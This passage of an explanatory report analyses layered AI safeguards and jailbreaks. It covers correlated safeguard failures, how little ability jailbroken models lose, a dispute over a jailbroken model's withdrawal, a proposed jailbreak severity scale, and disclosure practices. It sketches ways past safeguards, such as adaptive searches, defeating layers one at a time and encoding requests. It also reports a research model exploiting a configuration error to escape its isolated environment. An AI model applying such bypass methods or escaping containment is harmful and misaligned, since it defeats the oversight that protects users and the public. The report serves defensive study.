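| Perturbation vote | Runs altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | A separate classifier that reads prompts and answers | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Against the first search, the guard model provided nearly all the protection. Against the second, which had far fewer tries, it provided almost none, and the refusal prompt did best. No one could have predicted either result from the other. Combining those two safeguards might work well against both searches, but that combination was not one of the four pairs Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked.

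To see whether safeguards share failures, they first asked whether the same harmful requests got past each one when the attacker could write a new prompt for every safeguard. They measured this with a correlation, which is 0 if the successes are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If two safeguards each fail with probability p and the correlation is ρ, both fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

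For two layers that each miss 10 per cent, a correlation of 0.2 raises the joint figure from 1 to 2.8 per cent.

The 15 pairs of safeguards had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, leaving out the guard model, which blocked too much to give a useful correlation. Much of this correlation seems to arise because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, just as some parts of the missile-defence problem were harder for everybody. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same search repeatedly against the model with no safeguards, the successes in different runs had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly above that. After a correction for how easily the unguarded model answered each request, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

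The safeguards do fail together, but mostly because of the model and the requests. A developer who swapped one filter for another to fix this would probably find that the same requests still got through easily.

Next, they gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked anything. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. Four of the seven layers therefore gave almost no protection against these attacks, although the developer would still be paying for them. This kind of test needs an unguarded model for comparison, because otherwise filters that block nothing could be mistaken for filters that share the same flaw.

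Finally, they attacked whole stacks. With the guard model left out, the search got past the other six safeguards combined on 57 per cent of requests. The best of the six had let through 65 per cent alone, so adding the other five lowered the rate by about seven percentage points. None of the four pairs blocked more than its stronger member did alone. With the guard model included, the full stack let through 2 per cent and the guard model alone 3 per cent, a difference too small to mean much.

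Alotaibi and Ahmed also counted the requests that had beaten all six safeguards in separate tests. That gave 47 per cent, ten points below the stack's real failure rate, and the same kind of estimate was about seven to nine points too low for the pairs. They attribute the gap to safeguards interfering with one another. Luck in the search may explain much of it, however. Two runs against the unguarded model each succeed on 74 per cent of requests, and with a correlation of 0.62 both succeed on

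0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67, or 67 per cent.

Requiring success in two separate runs therefore lowers the figure by seven points with no safeguard present. Whatever the cause, the advice that developers should attack the assembled system is sound, because adding up separate tests makes a stack look safer than it is.

Interference between safeguards is easier to see in the refusals of harmless requests. The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. It also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from another set, chosen to provoke needless refusals. Both sets are much harder than ordinary traffic, so these figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's 0.05 per cent, but a product that behaved this way would be useless to many people with legitimate questions.

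It is unclear how far these results apply to Claude, because Vicuna-7B is small and old and the safeguards were mostly weak. On Llama-2, another small model that refuses more readily, none of 300 attempts got through the full stack, and successes were too rare to compare pairs of safeguards reliably. The method measures shared failures well only when the safeguards fail fairly often, so it would need a great many attacks to measure them in a system where 198,000 attempts produced one high-risk vulnerability.

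### Shared weaknesses in training methods

Dung and Mai (2026) ask a similar question about ways of training or designing AI systems to be safe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, they compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They base the comparison on reasoning rather than experiments and call it highly exploratory.

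Their main finding is that the cheap techniques share most of their weaknesses. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor could all fail if a model learned early to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer were not much easier than producing it. Two costlier approaches had fewer weaknesses, but a company racing its competitors may be unwilling to pay for them.

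Dung and Mai also recommend combining debate and representation engineering, which have different weak points. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. In representation engineering, developers find and alter a model's internal representation of a concept such as honesty. They say the combination would prevent almost all the failures on their list, but their table marks both techniques as vulnerable to a model that carries over its safety training to new situations in a dangerous way. Six of the seven techniques have this weakness, which is similar to the one that jailbreaks exploit.

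### A jailbroken model keeps most of its ability

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, and developers might have counted on this as one more layer of protection. An elaborate prompt takes up some of the model's capacity and leaves less for the question. Researchers call the loss a jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues found a large one on Claude Opus 4, whose score on a difficult multiple-choice science test fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and to 32.3 per cent under another, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

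Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that this protection shrinks as models improve, because more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, using five tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology. On average across the tests and jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its normal score, while Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost 7.7 per cent. Many of the jailbreaks put the request into code, and Haiku 4.5 often failed because it could not decode the question.

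A jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker may therefore get better help from a jailbroken new model than from an older one that has not been jailbroken. The most effective attack on the classifiers lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2 per cent, and versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifiers did not make the answers any worse than other versions did.

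Jailbreaks still reduce performance on harder work. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8 per cent on the test that required the most reasoning, against 12 per cent on the one that relied most on recall. In a preliminary experiment on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40 per cent. Multiple-choice tests may therefore overstate how much a jailbroken model would help with a long project. But the trend favours attackers, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a meaningful loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe. Developers should assume that a user who gets past the last safeguard has access to nearly everything the model can do.

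### Making the layers more independent

A less reliable layer can be the better addition if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the existing safeguard misses 10 per cent of attacks. If a second one misses 5 per cent, all of which the first also misses, then 5 per cent of attacks still get through. If the second instead misses 20 per cent, independently of the first, only 2 per cent get through. Dung and Mai draw the same conclusion for research. They would often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more dependable one that shares the weaknesses of the others.

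The clearest test of this idea used Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues tried several combinations of safeguards on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming. The scores of two text classifiers correlated more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with those of the small text classifier. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and it used less compute. Reading activations seems to provide information that a second reading of the text does not.

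Those attacks, however, were already written and could not adapt to the probe. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the middle probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts from a search that could check the probe's decisions. Anthropic's probe is probably harder to beat because it reads every layer of a much larger model, and Cunningham and colleagues found that probes reading fewer layers did worse. Outside attackers also can't normally see its score. The human red-teamers could adapt to the final system and still found only one high-risk vulnerability, but that test did not separate the probe's contribution from the classifier's.

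Attackers also need far fewer attempts if they can tell which layer stopped them. If three independent layers each let through one attempt in ten, beating all three at once takes 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can beat each layer separately and then combine the solutions might need about 30. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 attack by McKenzie and colleagues that broke a series of safeguards one stage at a time. A developer can make this harder by giving the same refusal, after the same delay, whichever layer blocked the request.

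More independence should come from layers that do not judge the wording of a single exchange, such as limits on who has access, or closing an account after repeated suspicious attempts. A prompt that gets past both the model and its classifier does not help the user pass an identity check. In OpenAI's research safeguards, one kind of layer has caught another's failure. EconoTimes reports that a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The isolation had failed again, but this time the monitors detected it, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

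## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the jailbreak severity scale

When someone gets past the safeguards of a publicly used model, its developer or a regulator has to decide whether the model can stay in service. Aircraft engineers make that decision about a cracked part by comparing the crack with the critical crack size, at which the part would fail. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic had no such measure for Claude Fable 5, and they drew opposite conclusions from the same report.

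### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic rates above every other model and all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

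In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total on red teaming and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic still said at launch that full resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. It also required customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, though it knew some customers would dislike this.

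By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials about it that night, and that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon would not discuss the calls, but said governments quite often ask for its advice on security risks.

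On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

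### The dispute over Amazon's report

Anthropic considered the finding minor. In its later tests, three less capable models (GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8) also found the vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of question ordinary defenders ask, and that the model had done what it was meant to do.

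The government did not publish its order or its reasons. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated.

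Anthropic was judging the answers in Amazon's report, while the government was worried about what else the model could do. A prompt that gets Fable 5 to find an easy vulnerability might or might not get it to find a hard one. If the code in the test contained only simple flaws, Fable 5 and Haiku 4.5 would do equally well on it, and the test could not show whether the jailbreak also gave access to Fable 5's greater abilities. Trying the same technique on harder targets would test that. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and Moussouris's reading of the report supports that, but the comparison with weaker models does not prove it.

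Anthropic also played the finding down a little. Its 12 June statement mentioned only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its fuller account on 30 June added a mention of the exploit code but still described the work as routine and defensive. Under the rules Anthropic published soon afterwards, Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block the writing of exploits.

On the main point, though, Anthropic's argument follows the reasoning behind damage tolerance. The company said withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. The government's complaint also has a precedent in aviation. Mechanics who replaced loose fasteners on the Boeing 707's stabilisers treated each replacement as an isolated repair, and Boeing never heard about the repairs.

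### The return of Fable 5

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to US companies and federal agencies, more than 100 of them according to Bove. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers it lets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. That figure does not measure how well the classifier handles refined variants of the reported technique. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

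The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If so, the order is hard to justify on the grounds that the original safeguards were weak, though a government could still reasonably hold that this model needed even stronger ones.

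Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, provide staff to help the testers, and notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. More testing before release should find more flaws, but the government had already helped test Fable 5. Early access might do more to improve the government's response to the next jailbreak report. Officials who had measured a model's abilities themselves could compare the report with their own results, and would be less likely to have to judge it overnight.

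### The safety margin

Many cybersecurity tasks serve both attackers and defenders, so Anthropic does not try to block them all. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models cannot | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
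| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing software patches | Allow, with some false alarms |

Most of what Anthropic calls the safety margin is the blocked part of the low-risk category. The classifiers deliberately block requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them reaches only other probably harmless requests. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it believes that none of the jailbreaks reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, got beyond the margin.

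Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and requests that score 80 or more are dangerous. If it blocks only requests that score 80 or more, a rewording that lowers the score by 5 points can get a dangerous request through. If it blocks from 50 upwards, the same rewording helps only requests that scored between 50 and 55, which aren't dangerous. A dangerous request's score would have to fall by more than 30 points. Real classifiers are less tidy than this example.

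The 30-point margin is like the spare strength in a wing, except that engineers measure the loads a wing meets in service before adding an allowance for error. Nobody has measured how far the cleverest rewording can lower a classifier's score, and attackers look for rewordings that lower it a lot. A universal jailbreak crosses the whole margin by definition. The margin also can't help with a dangerous request that the classifier gets completely wrong and scores at 10 from the start. It is a good defence against small and clumsy breaches, which are likely to be the most common.

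The cost can be large because harmful requests are rare. Imagine a million cybersecurity requests, of which 1,000 are harmful:

| Margin | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 950 (95%) | 9,990 (1%) |
| Wide | 990 (99%) | 49,950 (5%) |

In this invented case, the wider margin blocks about 1,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it blocks. That may still be worth it, because if attempts are independent, a persistent attacker would need 100 on average instead of 20, giving monitors more chances to notice.

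Fable 5's safety margin mostly hinders people who work in security, whereas an aircraft's safety margin mainly adds weight, which affects everyone on board. Some of those security workers would have used the model to repair the flaws that attackers exploit. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that its author triggered the classifier by asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks. Anthropic expected such blocks to frustrate users and accepted them to make the model's other abilities widely available.

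A blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 and the user gets a notice, which is a sensible compromise. A user blocked by mistake still gets an answer, and an attacker gets at most what Opus 4.8 already offers. But the user loses Fable 5's answer, and Fortune (2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, as finding Fable 5 better than almost every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin".

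### Mythos 5 and limits on access

Anthropic limits who can use Mythos 5 instead of blocking as many requests. This is closer to an operating limit than to a structural margin. The flight restrictions that experts wanted for older KC-135 tankers would have kept weakened wings away from some of the loads without making the wings stronger. Similarly, restricting Mythos 5 to vetted partners keeps most attackers away from its flaws but doesn't fix them.

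If one user in 100,000 would try to misuse a powerful hacking model, there would be 2,000 such people among 200 million users. If access were limited to 5,000 users, 50 employees at each of 100 vetted organisations, the expected number would be 0.05, even if vetting did no better than picking users at random. But an attacker who steals one of those 5,000 accounts gets a model with fewer safeguards. That makes a partner's account a much better target than an ordinary one, so how well the limit works depends on the partners' own security.

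The June order was an operating limit in form, since US citizens could have kept using both models. It became a complete shutdown because Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality and so could not enforce the limit. Nationality was also a poor guide to danger. Axios notes that Anthropic already kept foreign adversaries out, so the order's main additional effect was on allies and on foreigners living in the United States.

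Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 although it had fewer safeguards, which suggests that the government trusted vetting more than classifiers. Anthropic seems to agree for the high-risk category, since it plans to keep blocking those requests on Fable 5 until it can better tell who is asking. If it manages that, defenders could get the help they need without reducing the safety margin for everyone else.

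### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Resilient Cyber cites a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If every model has some jailbreak, the discovery of one means little until people know how severe it is. Resilient Cyber also mentions that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have got past Fable 5 with look-alike characters and fictional stories. Developers had no agreed way to judge whether this was more serious than Amazon's finding.

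Anthropic therefore started work on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early draft after Fable 5's return. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. The level comes from scores on four axes:

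| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other available tools can do the same | Experts get expert-level work or a large increase in speed |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
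| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

A jailbreak can score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation, or the reverse, because the first concerns skill in hacking and the second concerns skill in using language models. Unreliable answers lower the capability gain because an attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.

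The four scores are added together. A jailbreak's harm depends more on the product of its power and its spread than on their sum, and adding points can reflect this if each extra point stands for multiplying the harm by some factor. With a factor of 3 per point, for instance, 2 points on one axis and 1 on another give 3² × 3¹ = 3³, or 27. Capability gain needs a special rule because no number of points on a scale like this can represent zero harm. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

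The draft gives a point on any axis the same weight. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability totals 6, and so does one that scores 1, 2, 1 and 2. Both start at the same level, although the first gives experts dangerous help with a narrow range of tasks and the second gives many people a little help. Engineers have checked their formula for combining stress and crack length by breaking metal, but nobody has similarly checked the CJS sum against actual harm.

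The people grading the jailbreak can correct some of this by raising the calculated level, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output that is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software; a flaw that will take a long time to fix; and a jailbreak that becomes materially worse when combined with other known ones. The last resembles the cracks along Aloha's rivets, which were dangerous because there were other cracks nearby.

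A one-way rule makes sense when the developer does the grading, because the developer has a reason to grade low. But the rule protects only the total, and the developer also chooses the four scores behind it. Capability gain matters most, since a zero there ends the calculation. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's jailbreak would score zero on capability gain and be rated CJS-0. Someone who suspected that the technique also worked on harder targets would score it higher, so the scale would not have settled the dispute in June, though it would have made clear to both sides that the technique needed testing on those targets.

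### The Log4Shell example

On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that produces the same output can become less severe as the tools available to everyone else improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today is rated CJS-0, because the vulnerability is famous and every scanner detects it.

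In the worked example of the cracked plate, doubling the metal's toughness raised the critical crack size from 35 to 139 mm. The crack had not changed, but the plate could tolerate a larger one. Similarly, when organisations patch Log4Shell, the same knowledge does less damage. But capability gain also falls when attackers get another tool that finds the vulnerability. The jailbreak then adds less to the existing danger, although the world is no safer.

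This can hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose each new model, when jailbroken, helps attackers 10 per cent more than the best model already available. Each jailbreak would be scored as a small capability gain, but after ten such models attackers would have about 2.6 times (1.1^10) as much help as at the start. A fixed baseline would reveal the increase, but it would also produce high scores for jailbreaks that make no practical difference. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, called the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

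A moving baseline is appropriate for deciding how to respond to a single jailbreak, because withdrawing Fable 5 achieves little if GPT-5.5 offers the same help. Someone also needs to keep the old baseline for decisions about the whole industry.

### Comparison with software severity scores

Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber welcomes a common language for jailbreaks but warns against repeating the misuse of CVSS. Many organisations used its scores to decide what to repair first, although the basic score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected system. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random.

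Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can help an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. It relies on records of attackers' activity, so it should work best against opportunists who reuse known methods. A developer could collect similar records for jailbreaks. Anthropic's 30 days of retained data might show how many accounts had tried a technique, which would be stronger evidence than a guess at its discoverability.

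The CJS scale improves on a basic CVSS score by accounting for how available the technique is and what attackers could do without it, but it leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's live systems. A jailbreak that is only a nuisance in the chatbot could be a disaster in the other model. This is a serious gap for anyone deploying a model, though perhaps a smaller one for Fable 5 in June, when the worry was about what information attackers could get from it.

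*Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, a study from July 2026, takes the deployment into account by grading what an AI agent did. Its levels run from 0, where the agent does only what its user asked, to 6, where one harmful action leads to a worse one, as when an agent sends private material to an outsider and then deletes the record. The study applied the scale to AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents under attack. Under one defence, no attack succeeded by the usual count, but the agent still took an action outside its permitted scope. A panel of AI judges mostly agreed with the fixed rules for grading, but they all tended to miss chains of escalating actions, which are the most severe cases. This grading gives a developer good evidence about an incident or a test, but it can't be applied to a jailbreak that nobody has yet used on the system.

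Existing software vulnerability scores are a poor substitute. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied four scoring systems, including CVSS, to 56 attacks on language models and found that the scores hardly varied between types of attack. They combined assessments from three language models, so the graders may account for some of the similarity. Still, scores that vary so little don't help in choosing which flaws to repair.

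Resilient Cyber also questions whether developers should own a scale that grades their own products. It would prefer an independent body and suggests OWASP, a non-profit security organisation that was already working on a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in it, but the objection is a good one. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. A shared scale is better than a separate one for each company, but the objection still applies because the Forum's members are also developers.

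### Whether a score could tell a regulator when to ground a model

Unlike a critical crack size, a CJS level does not mark a point of failure. Someone would still have to decide at which level a model must be withdrawn, for example at CJS-4 but not at CJS-3, and Anthropic's draft does not propose such a rule. The company promises to start preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A regulator who wants to prevent the damage would have to act earlier.

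A low score is probably more useful than a high one. If independent testers confirm that a jailbreak adds nothing to what widely available tools can do, its discovery is a poor reason to withdraw the model. A high score leaves several options open, just as the FAA could respond to Lusaka with extra inspections. A regulator could give the developer a few days to block the technique, or temporarily restrict the model to vetted users. Blocking only the dangerous subject would spare most users, but that would have been difficult with Amazon's technique, which Anthropic describes as essentially asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. Blocking such requests would also block a lot of ordinary programming.

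Regulators may also have to act before anyone knows the score. Suppose each level is five times as serious as the one below, so that CJS-1 counts as 1 and CJS-4 as 125. If officials are 90 per cent sure that a jailbreak is CJS-1 but think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is CJS-4, the expected severity is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 125 = 13.4,

which lies between CJS-2 (5) and CJS-3 (25). A small chance of the worst case outweighs everything else. This is the best argument for what the government did on 12 June, when it had known of the report for less than a day. But it supports a short pause for testing better than an order with no stated end, and testing capability gain need not take long. On the evening of the order, Anthropic could already name GPT-5.5 as a model with the same abilities.

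The score can also change overnight. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the maximum score if someone posts it online. A regulator cannot predict from a CJS-2 rating when the jailbreak will become CJS-3, so it makes sense to consider how severe the jailbreak would be if it were public.

A model with no known jailbreak has no score, although Anthropic considers it likely that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release could assume a CJS-4 jailbreak and estimate how much harm it could do before the developer noticed and stopped it. The scale would help describe the assumed flaw, but the harm would depend on monitoring, access limits and how quickly the developer could repair the model.

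A threshold can guide developers only if they know what it is. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the June order most likely rested on a 2018 law that lets the Department of Commerce tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs an export licence. The department had often used such letters for computer chips, but never so broadly. Just Security urged the department to explain the threat, what would remove it, and whether other models might face the same treatment. The official who spoke to Axios gave part of an answer, saying that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. That sets a threshold for a model's abilities but not for the severity of a jailbreak. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish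 it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

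## DeepSeek-V4-Pro and unrepaired jailbreaks: disclosure, patching and open weights

Anthropic took less than three weeks to block the technique in Amazon's report. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models as open weights, apparently never blocked a jailbreak for its V3.2 model that someone had posted on social media. When FAR.AI tried the same prompt on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, it still worked.

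### FAR.AI's test

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, sent V4-Pro high-risk requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They used DeepSeek's own online service, as any customer could. The model refused every request that they made directly. They then tried three jailbreaks:

| Jailbreak | Attacker's time | Success rate |
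|---|---|---|
| The public one for V3.2 | 15 minutes | 100% |
| A second | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| A third | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The jailbreak succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time on every subject. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, much as Zhu and colleagues found with the most capable Claude models. V4-Pro would have scored perfectly on a test that used only direct requests.

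The public jailbreak is the most damning of the three because it shows that DeepSeek either did not check for a flaw it could have read about or did not repair it. The other two show only that V4-Pro had flaws, which one should assume about any model. A developer can keep a file of published jailbreaks and run them all against each new model before release, and testing V4-Pro against this one would have taken minutes.

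### How a jailbreak flaw differs from a crack

Engineers can set inspection intervals for aircraft because a crack grows a little with each flight. Ordinary use does not make a jailbreak flaw worse, so V4-Pro is as easy to jailbreak after a billion harmless conversations as it was when DeepSeek finished training it. But the number of people who know how to jailbreak it can stay at one for a year or reach thousands in an afternoon.

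Researchers can follow some of this spread. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks in 2023 and voted on whether they worked. The votes gave a rough measure of each jailbreak's daily popularity. But such records include only jailbreaks that someone has made public, and a careful attacker would keep theirs private.

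Cracks also vary between aircraft. Only some of the 707s with the same stabiliser as the Lusaka aircraft had cracked spars, whereas a jailbreak that works on one copy of a model works on every identical copy. Having identical copies also helps the developer. Operators of the 707 had to add a fourth chord to each aircraft, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can protect every user with one patch.

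However, the patch may fix less than it seems to. When a developer trains a classifier to recognise one technique, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, the underlying model still gives the harmful answer to anyone who gets past the classifier. Fixing the model itself would mean retraining it, much as the Air Force eventually redesigned the F-5's wing. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining is slow and expensive, so a model's refusal training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate classifier is much quicker to update.

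### Reporting a jailbreak

Before a developer can patch anything, it has to hear about the flaw, and the person who found it often works somewhere else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe how difficult it can be to pass on the news. Gleave runs FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, so theirs is the reporters' side of the story. This is how they found the main developers' arrangements in August 2026:

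| Developer | Route for reporting | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, for weapons-related jailbreaks | Bounty programmes, which pay for findings | The company must accept the researcher, who signs a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Programme open to anyone | No payment and no such agreement; the finder may tell other developers, and may publish at a time coordinated with Anthropic |
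| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons in the product | No way to describe the method, and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | None stated |
| Meta | No route for jailbreaks | – |

The bounty programmes' agreements have no time limit. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks that it has already fixed, and it is unclear whether a finder may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. Outside the programmes, a report may get no real response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is part of the reason, since a written record of a known flaw could later help someone prove negligence.

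Developers have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret for a while, because publishing it before the patch helps attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and propose a limited embargo, after which the finder could describe the work in general terms. Software companies have long handled vulnerabilities this way. The comparison is imperfect because a jailbreak patch may leave the weakness in place, and even a general description could then help someone find a variant. That might justify a longer embargo for the worst jailbreaks, but hardly a permanent one that also keeps the information from governments and other developers.

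*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most asked only for the model's name, although a developer also needs to know its version and how the person was using it. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The paper found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when a competitor's model plausibly has the same flaw. The finder therefore has to report the flaw to each company separately, and if they stop after the first, the other models stay exposed.

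After the Lusaka crash, the FAA could order every operator of the aircraft to inspect it, but nobody does this for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse like the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed software vulnerabilities between finders and companies since 1988. Longpre and colleagues built a smaller piece of such a system, a form with six required questions that can send one report to many developers, agencies and databases. It does not store the reports centrally, because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target. It is not yet known whether the form leads to faster repairs.

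### Repairing jailbreaks quickly

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) introduced a method that many later defences build on, though the models it tested are now long out of date. The team took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write many variants of each, and trained a classifier on the variants. New attacks of the same kinds then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered versions that the classifier had not seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Refusals of harmless requests rose only a little. Without the variants, attacks still succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 1.3 per cent with the full set.

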